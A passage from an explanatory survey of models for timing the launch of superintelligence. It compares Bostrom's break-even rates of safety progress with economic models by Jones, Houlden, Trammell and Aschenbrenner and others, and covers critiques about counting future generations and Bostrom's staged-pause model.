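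Spreading risk evenly over the century also hides when these dangers arise. McAleese treats the danger from a new technology as a transition risk, which arises when the technology is invented. Suppose that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that in ten years a new biotechnology will arrive with a single 1-in-30 chance of ending humanity, unless a superintelligence is there to prevent it. Ignoring other dangers, launching just before the biotechnology arrives gives a 93.0% chance of a good ending. Launching just after gives 89.9%, and the chance doesn't return to 93% until almost six years later. The best choice is therefore to launch either before the danger or well after it.

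McAleese would prefer to slow all dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy that Bostrom named differential technological development. If biotechnology slows down along with AI, d stays low during the wait, which lowers the break-even rate. McAleese admits that this would require a great deal of coordination. Without that coordination, he thinks an extra year of delay might still reduce total risk, but delays of hundreds or thousands of years probably would not.

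### Does leaving out future people decide the answer?

At a launch risk of 20%, the two views disagree about whether to wait if safety progress is between 0.4% and 9.2% a year. Both favor launching now if progress is slower and waiting if it is faster, though for very different lengths of time.

Bostrom's critics argue that counting only living people makes his paper misleading. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this restriction very uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom states the restriction openly, but Häggström calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating what one view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this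 analysis now and postponing the one that counts future generations to a future that may never come.

The 2003 essay already considered this restriction, arguing that someone who mainly cares about existing people has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. The 2026 paper puts numbers on that tradeoff.

A commenter on the forum version objected that the ethical framework fixes the result in advance, because it assumes that humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the living and that only AI can provide it. The commenter added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on extremely slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom's now-or-never comparison does not go quite that far, because it requires a chance of success above about 3%, but it would approve a gamble with a 5% chance of success and a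 95% chance of extinction.

The commenter also complained that the paper drops its condition at important moments, such as when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. Bostrom pointed to the title, which refers to considerations for existing people. The commenter replied that existing people care about the future of humanity, not only the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström makes the same point. Bostrom suggests that the wish of the old to protect their grandchildren and the wish of the young to save their parents might roughly cancel out, but Häggström notes that this covers only relatives who are already alive. He adds that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not name even 1% and would think the question absurd.

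Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches. A break-even rate cannot settle who may decide, because it only shows when waiting is worthwhile.

Bostrom replied on the forum that he regards the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more complex view, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which competing ethical theories bargain over decisions. The effect on the threshold depends on how one combines the theories. If one adds up lives, future people outnumber living people so heavily that the threshold stays at 0.08 points a year. A commenter who favors faster AI development objected that this makes billions of living people count for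 almost nothing. If instead each theory's stake in a successful launch counts as equally large, and the theories then receive shares of the vote, the combined threshold is a weighted average of their thresholds. With equal shares, it is about 1.0 point a year at a risk of 20%. If the person-affecting view gets a tenth of the vote, it is 0.26 points, more than three times the purely impersonal figure.

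Bostrom also defended his choice by arguing that voters and governments put little weight on people who might exist in future millennia, and relatively little on living foreigners. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population, and often leave debts to their successors. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which participants, when asked plainly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

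The critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. The critic also argued that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people went on to have happy lives. Bostrom agreed that governments follow no single moral view consistently, and claimed only that concern for current citizens describes them better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. The critic accepted that governments do not weigh future people equally, but replied that this is far from indifference to extinction. Both can be right, because all of their examples fit a weight for future people that is well below equality but above zero. The examples do not show how large that weight is, and the threshold changes by a factor of almost four between giving the living a tenth of the vote and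 giving them half.

### Break-even rates under each view

The table lists the break-even rates at a launch risk of 20%, from highest to lowest. Several rows come from Bostrom's extended models, in which a pure discount rate makes later years count for less, life may be two or ten times better after a successful launch, and risk aversion makes each additional year worth less the more years a person already has. The row with risk aversion assumes a moderate degree of it and gives the fall needed over the first full year, not the rate at the starting moment. Bostrom also argues that giving priority to people who are worse off would favor an earlier launch, and so raise the break-even rate, but he provides no formula for it. The rows for future generations use a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year unless otherwise noted.

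| Whose interests count, and how | Break-even fall (points a year) | Break-even progress (relative fall over a year) |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, 3% discount rate, life ten times better after launch | 4.09 | 18.5% |
| People alive today, 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 2.86 | 13.3% |
| People alive today, base case | 1.93 | 9.2% |
| People alive today, 1.5% discount rate | 1.63 | 7.8% |
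| People alive today, 3% discount rate, life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.5 | 7.6% |
| People alive today, 3% discount rate | 1.33 | 6.4% |
| Future generations, 1.5% discount rate, life vastly better after launch | 1.28 | 6.2% |
| Equal votes for the living and for future generations | 1.0 | 4.9% |
| People alive today, 5% discount rate | 0.93 | 4.5% |
| People alive today, current death rate of 0.76% | 0.53 | 2.6% |
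| A tenth of the vote for the living, the rest for future generations | 0.26 | 1.3% |
| Future generations, no discounting | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| Future generations, without Ord's risks from new technology | 0.003 | 0.01% |
| Future generations, no other dangers at all | 0.0000001 | almost zero |

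## What do economists' models of growth and extinction risk say about the price of waiting?

Bostrom and Binder measure the benefit of a launch in lives, while economists also count what people consume. In their models, a year of waiting deprives people, including those who survive the wait, of the higher incomes and better health that the technology would have brought. The loss depends heavily on how much an already comfortable person gains from becoming richer.

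### How long should a planner run a dangerous AI?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, Charles Jones (2023) describes a planner who can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g, say 10% a year. Each year of running it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, T, and then switches the AI off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

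e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT)),

where c0 is consumption per person today and u is the wellbeing that a year of consumption gives, with death counted as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply every option equally, so they have no effect on the best T.

An extra year of running the AI adds growth of g and carries an extinction risk of δ. Jones compares the two using v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The planner should keep running the AI until v = g/δ. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With growth of 10% a year, the AI is worth switching on only if the yearly extinction risk is below 10%/6, or 1.7%.

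As people get richer, v rises, because losing a life means losing more and another dollar matters less. How quickly it rises depends on the utility function, for which Jones uses a standard form:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū sets the value of being alive, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. With γ above 1, wellbeing can never exceed ū. If γ = 2, the average American today has a wellbeing of 6 and the maximum is 7, so even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth.

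The table shows Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk. The last column is calculated from his formula.

| Utility | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction | Gain in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 12% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | 1.4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | 0.7% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so his result shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk, and the 40 years should not be read as a recommendation.

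Poorer people should accept more risk in this model. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their consumption, and gains from running the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is 0.8%.

### Why longer lives count for more than higher incomes

Jones's richer model is closer to the launch models. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adoption carries a one-time extinction risk, which is equivalent to p. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. Future wellbeing counts for 1% less each year, after allowing for births.

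With γ = 2, 10% growth and no change in the death rate, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%. If growth is 10% and AI also halves the death rate, the limit is 29%. With γ = 3, the same halving raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%.

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years keep adding value even when wellbeing per year is near its ceiling, ū. For people near that ceiling, the value of the future is roughly ū divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers that sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, so a gamble with a 25% chance of losing everything breaks even. If the discount rate is zero, the same reasoning gives a break-even risk of 1 − m1/m0, where m0 is the current death rate and m1 is the reduced one. This is Bostrom's cut-off for launching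 now or never.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. When Jones reduces the yearly discount, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, the limit for a launch that brings infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because a catastrophe now destroys more. If the death rate halves, the limit rises to 91%. He holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

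A planner who would accept a 91% extinction risk rather than give up AI forever could still prefer to wait. On the same assumptions, a planner facing a 20% risk today would gain from waiting another year if the risk is falling by at least 0.4 percentage points a year. The 0.4-point figure comes from a calculation that adds a launch date to Jones's model.

Much of this caution about consumption depends on the ceiling on utility. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise find that a planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. But new technology could raise the ceiling itself. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy antibiotics or a telephone, and people with unlimited money today may be missing goods that an advanced AI would invent. If AI raised the ceiling by a tenth, the limit on acceptable extinction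 risk for γ = 2 and no health gain would rise from 4.9% to about 14%.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower all of his limits.

### A break-even rate from Jones's model

Jones's model leaves out safety progress, though he remarks that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further. Adding a launch date to the model gives a break-even rate of risk decline. In a year's wait, deaths and discounting take away 2% of the value of a launch that would have succeeded. But people also live through that year, and they are 2% richer when the launch comes.

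With γ = 2 and no health gain, a successful launch is worth 342 units and the year of life during a one-year delay is worth 6. At a launch risk of 1%, the delay loses 1.98% of the 342. The year of life offsets 1.76% and ordinary growth offsets 0.05%, so the risk has to fall by only 0.18 percentage points to make up the difference. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, all with 10% growth after launch.

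| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | Break-even fall at a risk of 1% (points a year) | Break-even fall at a risk of 20% (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-logarithmic utility, no health gain | 35% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Near-logarithmic utility, death rate halves | 57% | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| γ = 2, no health gain | 4.9% | 0.18 | below zero |
| γ = 2, death rate halves | 29% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
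| γ = 3, no health gain | 1.9% | 0.09 | below zero |
| γ = 3, death rate halves | 26.5% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Bostrom's base case, for comparison | 97% | 2.40 | 1.93 |

Where the entry is negative, waiting a year is better than launching even if the risk does not fall at all. In every case based on Jones's model, the break-even rate is less than half of Bostrom's.

### Houlden's pause

Houlden (2024), an EA Forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends Jones's simpler model, in which the planner runs the AI for a limited time. In the extension, consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, which makes switching it on less attractive. With near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

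He then lets the planner pause before running the AI, while safety research lowers its yearly risk. He raises the AI's growth rate to 30% and considers a six-month pause that cuts the risk from 1% a year to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if returns to consumption diminish slowly and either the discount rate is low or the cut is the larger one. The largest gain is 3.27% in the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%. When the planner can choose the length of the pause and the risk shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a year, the best pause lasts five years in one case, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which lowers it to 0.27%. A lower discount rate lengthens the pause.

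In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. The program had stopped at local optima, and the corrected version finds pauses that the original table missed.

During a short pause, the planner gives up the difference between fast and ordinary growth but avoids the AI's extinction risk. The pause is worthwhile if the lasting reduction in risk is worth more than the net loss from pausing. With γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and Houlden's other figures, the whole future is worth about 329 units. A year's pause forgoes extra growth worth 3.61 units and avoids extinction risk worth 3.29, a net loss of 0.32. Lowering the yearly risk by one percent of its value, from 1% to 0.99%, gains 0.078 units, so the risk has to fall by about 4% of its value per year of pause to break even. The planner would run this AI for only 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2.4%, so a 4%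 decline lowers the total risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

The corresponding rate is about 2% for logarithmic utility and 5% for γ = 3. These calculations suggest that Houlden's six-month results understate the value of pausing. With γ = 2 and the larger cut in risk, a recalculation gives a gain of about 0.2% at a discount rate of either 2% or 5%, whereas Houlden reports a loss. Waiting loses little here because the planner is already near the ceiling of wellbeing, so having the option to run the AI raises the value of the future by only about 1%.

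Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally. His model also assumes that a pause produces safety by itself, though he points out that a real pause would need investment in safety research.

### Spending money instead of time

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, a typical American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, more than a year of GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

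In his baseline, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1%, which arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people alive now. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best spending rate rises to 29.5%.

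Because nobody knows how well spending to reduce extinction risk would work, Jones runs ten million simulations that vary the size of the risk, the share that money can remove, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or money barely reduces it.

The baseline policy removes 0.33 percentage points of risk. In Bostrom's base case, that reduction would justify a delay of about seven weeks, and with Binder's figures for future generations, more than three years. Planners who count only living people therefore have a strong reason to pay for safety before they consider waiting for it. In Jones's model, however, half the risk remains no matter how much people spend. Waiting could still be worthwhile if that half would shrink with time, as researchers learn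 things they could not learn faster with a bigger budget.

### When faster growth makes the future safer

In Jones's model and Houlden's, switching the AI off makes the world safe. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead assumes that humanity already has technologies that could destroy it. He argues that people may be living through a "time of perils", in which they are advanced enough to face grave danger but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth raises the danger at first, but it also makes people willing to pay for protection sooner, so it can improve humanity's chance of surviving in the long run.

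Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a paper with the same title, separate two parts of this argument. If each level of technology carries its own extinction hazard per year, total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Moving through the same levels faster reduces the time spent at each and so lowers the total. Stopping forever at any level with a nonzero hazard makes a catastrophe eventually certain, as never launching does in Binder's model.

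The other part concerns policy. As people get richer, they value life more and extra consumption less, so a rational government gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

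Survival in their model requires γ above 1. With γ at 1 or below, consumption stays so attractive that even a rational government never cuts the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The curvature that makes Jones's planner cautious about AI thus also makes growth protective. Faster growth also helps only if safety measures can outpace the danger from new technology without people having to consume less.

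Whether speed helps depends on whether the danger is a state risk, which builds up over time, or a transition risk, which comes from the discoveries themselves. Suppose the next stage of technology takes 20 years to cross at today's pace and carries a total risk of 2%. Crossing it twice as fast cuts a state risk to 1%. A transition risk stays at 2% at any speed if each discovery carries a fixed danger, and could rise to 4% if discoveries are more dangerous when many arrive together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of the paper, conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

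The 2024 results apply when every technology that affects risk, including protective technology, speeds up or slows down together, so they do not cover a pause in AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may work better than changing the overall pace. They also give an example in which acceleration is fatal because protection improves with calendar time, regardless of how fast other technology grows. If dangerous technology grows as the square root of time, total risk in their formula is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero.

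Launch-timing models resemble that example, since p falls with each year of safety work whether or not the launch comes sooner. Only one part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument carries over, the hazard of 0.1% a year from existing technology. This hazard is the same size as Binder's background extinction risk, so it adds equally little to the break-even rate. A blanket pause that also halted protective technology would do more harm than a pause in AI alone, because it would also prolong the dangerous period.

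### Would it pay to pause science as a whole?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the dangers it creates. John von Neumann argued that prohibiting technology goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. Clancy replies that even if von Neumann was right, the argument may not apply today. If transformative AI could arrive soon, Clancy writes, several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

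Jones's utility function with γ = 2 gives a rough threshold for a general pause. Losing a year of ordinary 2% growth leaves people 2% poorer at every later date than they would have been. With a discount rate of 2%, avoiding that loss is worth an extinction risk of about 0.15 percentage points. With a discount rate of 0.2%, it is worth only about 0.03 percentage points, because the lost consumption matters less to later, richer generations, while extinction would prevent all of them from living. A hazard of 0.1% a year lies between these thresholds, so if a year's discoveries caused all of it, a planner with the higher discount rate would let science continue and one with the lower rate would pause. The calculation leaves out medical progress, which would raise both thresholds. It also assumes that the danger comes from new discoveries, since a pause in science would not reduce danger from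 existing technology.

### Why the answers differ from the life-years models

With γ = 2, a halved death rate and a launch risk of 20%, the break-even rate in Jones's model is 0.26 points a year, compared with 1.93 in Bostrom's base case. Most of the gap comes from the models' different assumptions about death. If people in Jones's model could expect to live 1,400 years after a successful launch instead of 200, the break-even rate would rise to 0.65. If they also died at Bostrom's 2.5% a year before the launch, instead of 1%, the break-even rate would reach 1.85. The remaining difference is small, even though Jones's model still includes discounting, future births and economic growth.

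The death rate before launch is therefore the most important of these inputs. Jones's 1% is much closer to the current rate of 0.76% than Bostrom's 2.5% is.

The curvature of utility matters most when AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. At a 1% risk, going from near-logarithmic utility to γ = 2 cuts the break-even rate from 0.69 points to 0.18 if the death rate stays the same, but only from 1.09 to 0.63 if it halves. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer therefore has little reason to hurry, unless their utility is close to logarithmic.

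Extinction risk from other causes matters in the same way. If a successful launch would end a 0.1% annual risk of this kind, then with γ = 2 and no health gain, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, and the break-even rate at a 1% risk rises from 0.18 to 0.27 points. Ending that 0.1% risk would make little difference to a planner who expects a launch to save most of the people now alive from dying of old age.

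## Does waiting buy more safety before or after the system exists?

The calculations so far assume that a superintelligence is ready to launch today and that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk every year. But nobody can launch one yet, and research may go much faster at some times than at others, so a year of waiting may be worthwhile at one stage and wasteful at another. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 runs from today until a system exists that could be launched. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and full-scale deployment.

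### Why progress might come in a burst

During Phase 1, safety researchers can study weaker systems, develop theory, and design techniques that seem likely to carry over to stronger ones. They cannot test this work on the eventual system because they do not yet know its algorithms or architecture. Bostrom expects only moderate progress under these conditions.

Once the system exists, researchers can run it in a closed environment, probe its behavior, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and build oversight into the actual model. They can also put the system itself to work on safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It cannot last, because researchers solve the easiest problems first, so he divides the pause into four stages:

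| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10%, as in Phase 1 |
| Phase 2d | no end | 2% |

Bostrom chose these rates to make the reasoning concrete, and nobody has measured them. He returns progress in 2c to the Phase 1 rate because he expects the advantage of having the real system and the shortage of easy problems to roughly cancel out.

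On these figures, the first 3.6 months of the pause remove 30% of the risk, as much as seven years of Phase 1 research at 5% a year. The first 1.3 years remove 48%, which would take almost 13 years in Phase 1. (These conversions, and the other figures in this section that are not in Bostrom's tables, are calculated from his formulas.)

His last reason for expecting a burst is weaker than the others. Probing a finished system could help at once, but a system that does safety research might become more useful as the pause goes on, and people would have to check its results before they had reason to trust it.

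### Why the best pauses fall on the same few dates

The planner in this model counts only people alive today, discounts later years at 3%, expects life to be twice as good after a successful launch, and is mildly risk-averse. Without the risk aversion, the risk bar at each stage is

p* = 0.0396 / (0.055 + r).

Waiting a year loses 5.5% of the value of a successful launch, the sum of a 2.5% death rate and a 3% discount rate. Subtracting the value of the year that people live through while they wait leaves a net loss of 3.96%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk of launching is above a break-even level, which rises as safety progress slows. That level is about 3% when safety work removes 70% of the risk a year, 12% at 25%, 37% at 5% and 53% at 2%.

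Suppose the risk is 50% on the day the system becomes available, and progress in 2c is 5% a year. The table shows the risk over the course of the pause.

| Time into the pause | Stage that begins | Risk | Fall in risk at that moment (points a year) | Break-even fall (points a year) | Risk bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2a | 50.0% | 60 | 1.2 | 3% |
| 3.6 months | 2b | 34.8% | 10 | 2.0 | 12% |
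| 1.3 years | 2c | 26.1% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 37% |
| 6.3 years | 2d | 20.2% | 0.4 | 2.9 | 53% |

During the first two stages, the risk falls several times faster than the break-even rate, so waiting is clearly better. After 1.3 years, the decline slows to about half the break-even rate, and the planner launches at a risk of 26%. A day earlier, the planner would have launched only if the risk were 12% or lower. The system has hardly changed in that day, but another year of waiting has become much less useful.

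The jump explains why very different starting risks lead to the same pause. Any risk that is between 12% and 37% after 1.3 years is too high to launch just before that date and low enough to launch just after it.

Risk aversion lowers the bars to roughly 2%, 8%, 27% and 43%, because a failed launch leaves people with very few years of life, and a risk-averse planner gives the first years the most weight. With these bars, starting risks between about 3% and 12% lead to a launch at 3.6 months, those between about 17% and 51% to a launch at 1.3 years, and those above 75% to a launch at 6.3 years. The example only just falls in the middle group, since its 26.1% is below the bar of 27%.

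Bostrom computes the best pause for eight scenarios that differ in the length of Phase 1 and the rate of ordinary progress. The percentages at the top are the risk of launching today, before any Phase 1 research.

| Phase 1, and progress in both Phase 1 and 2c | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| None, 10% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
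| 5 years, 5% a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 years, 10% a year | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years, 5% a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 years, 10% a year | none | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, 5% a year | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
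| 20 years, 10% a year | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

He also gives results for starting risks of 1%, where the best pause is always zero, and 99%, where it is about the same as for 95%. Of his 56 cases, 44 call for a pause, and 32 of those pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The other 12 end partway through a stage, when the risk falls low enough to launch. Pauses are shorter after a long Phase 1 because much of the risk has already gone. For example, if risk falls by 10% a year for 20 years, a 95% risk drops to 12% before the system exists.

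The three dates come from the stage lengths that Bostrom assumed. If the first burst lasted six months, the 3.6-month pauses would become six-month pauses. Whatever the stage lengths, the advice remains to pause while progress is fast and launch soon after it slows, unless the risk is still very high.

Correcting the model's death rate, which is more than three times the current 0.76% a year, also changes the advice fairly little. The break-even rates without risk aversion fall to about 2%, 7%, 25% and 38%, and the best pause in the example lengthens from 1.3 years to a little over two.

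### Should the planner hurry through Phase 1?

The scenarios above fix the date when the system becomes available. Bostrom then also lets the planner shorten Phase 1, even to zero. Skipping a year of Phase 1 gives up that year's safety progress, but the pause still begins with the full burst of progress.

He reports the results relative to the date on which the system would have arrived by default. In 34 of the 42 cases with a Phase 1 to shorten, the best launch comes before that date. Counted from today, the results are simpler, because the best launch date turns out to be the same whether the default arrival is 5, 10 or 20 years away:

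| Progress in Phase 1 and 2c | 1% risk today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 7.2 years | 10.0 years |
| 10% a year | now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 8.0 years | 9.5 years |

The default date doesn't affect the result because a year of Phase 1 and a year of 2c remove the same share of the risk. If the risk is 20% or more, the planner always wants the 1.3 years of fast progress, then decides how many slow years to add, with little preference for putting them before or after the fast period. Slow years are worthwhile only while the risk at launch would otherwise be above a threshold. That threshold is around 30% if slow progress cuts the risk by 5% a year and the planner has Bostrom's risk aversion. A planner who starts at 50% gets below it with fast progress alone and skips Phase 1. One who starts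 at 95% also needs almost nine slow years.

Comparing four plans for the same situation shows the case for hurrying and then pausing. Suppose a launch today carries a 50% risk, the system would arrive in ten years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The last column gives the expected value in discounted years of life at today's quality, without risk aversion. Never launching is worth 18.2 such years.

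| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default arrival, no pause | year 10 | 30% | 34.0 |
| Default arrival, then a pause | year 11.3 | 16% | 37.9 |
| Immediate arrival, no pause | now | 50% | 32.6 |
| Immediate arrival, then a pause | year 1.3 | 26% | 46.0 |

Of the four options, hurrying and then pausing is the best, and hurrying without a pause is the worst. Hurrying and then pausing is safer than launching on arrival in year ten, even though the launch comes almost nine years earlier. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

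In a few cases, it is best to speed up development even though the launch comes no earlier. If the starting risk is 95%, the system would normally arrive in ten years, and risk falls by only 5% of its value each year until it does, the best launch date is also ten years from now. Launching on that date carries a 57% risk if development takes its normal course, but a 32% risk if the planner brings the system forward by 1.3 years and spends that time studying it.

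These results assume a planner who can move the arrival date at will. Bostrom concedes that the length of Phase 1 may be hard to change much, since it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He expects company leaders or policymakers to have more control over the length of the pause, and expects a change to the pause to matter more than an equal change to Phase 1.

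They also need the pause to happen. If a planner brings the system forward and competitors or investors then force an immediate launch, the result is the third plan instead of the fourth. In the example, if the slow route is certain to include its pause, hurrying is better only if the chance of pausing afterwards is above 40%. If the pause is equally likely on both routes, a 15% chance is enough, because this planner values arriving ten years early highly.

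### Would future generations want to hurry?

The advice to hurry depends on counting only people alive today. With Binder's background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and no discounting, the risk thresholds for launching are 0.08% in 2a, 0.3% in 2b, 1.9% in 2c and 4.7% in 2d. A planner who starts the pause at a 50% risk would wait through the burst, the five slow years and about 72 years of the final stage, then launch after 78 years at a risk of 4.7%.

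Such a planner would rather prolong Phase 1, because progress of 5% a year before the system exists is faster than the 2% a year at the end of the pause. If the 5% rate could last, the best plan would be to spend about 46 years in Phase 1 and launch six years after the system arrives, at a risk of 1.9%. Both kinds of planner want to pause through the burst, but they disagree about how fast to approach it, which is the more immediate question for a government deciding on the pace of development.

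### What if the world becomes safer or more dangerous?

The death rate might change at about the time the system arrives. Bostrom tests this by changing mortality at the start of the pause. In one version, a cure for aging arrives and the death rate immediately falls to 1 in 1,400 a year, the level he expects after a successful launch. In the other, the world becomes more dangerous and the death rate doubles to 1 in 20. These are the best pauses when there is no Phase 1 and progress in 2c is 5% a year:

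| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | 5% risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |
| 1 in 20 | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |

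A cure for aging roughly halves the break-even rates, to about 1%, 5%, 19% and 30% with a 3% discount rate and no risk aversion, because fewer people die during the wait. The remaining rates are due entirely to impatience for a better life.

The pause at a 20% risk stays at 1.3 years even with the cure. Bostrom says the cure's effect is limited because most of the safety gains come early in the pause, leaving little to wait for, and because discounting at 3% a year makes the planner impatient even if nobody is dying. Halving the discount rate gives much longer pauses, but that row of the table changes two assumptions at once, so we can't tell from it how much is due to the cure alone.

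Doubling the death rate raises the break-even rates to about 5%, 18%, 49% and 65%. Bostrom calls the effect on the pauses fairly modest. Even then, a planner facing a 20% risk would pause for more than six months, because safety progress in the first months is so fast that almost no ordinary danger outweighs it.

Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes suddenly, it is more likely to rise than to fall. Systems just short of general intelligence could help people to make new biological weapons, build swarms of autonomous drones or set off a major war, while new medicines take years to pass clinical trials and reach billions of patients. He sees this as a further reason to keep the pause short. On the forum, however, he wrote that AI might speed up longevity medicine before it becomes fully general, and that this is another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

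### What if progress speeds up instead of slowing down?

Comparing the current risk with the current bar works in this model because progress only slows during the pause. The bar rises at each step while the risk falls, so once the risk is below the bar, it stays there, and no later stage is worth waiting for.

The rule can fail if progress speeds up. Suppose the system arrives with a risk of 20%, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk a year for two years, while AI research assistants are still unreliable, and 50% a year after that. The break-even rate at the start is 37% a year, so launching at once is best under the rule. With the same assumptions as before and no risk aversion, launching at once is worth 52.1 years per person. Waiting two years lowers the value to 49.7, but waiting 3.8 years raises it to 53.5, because the risk has fallen to 5.3% by then.

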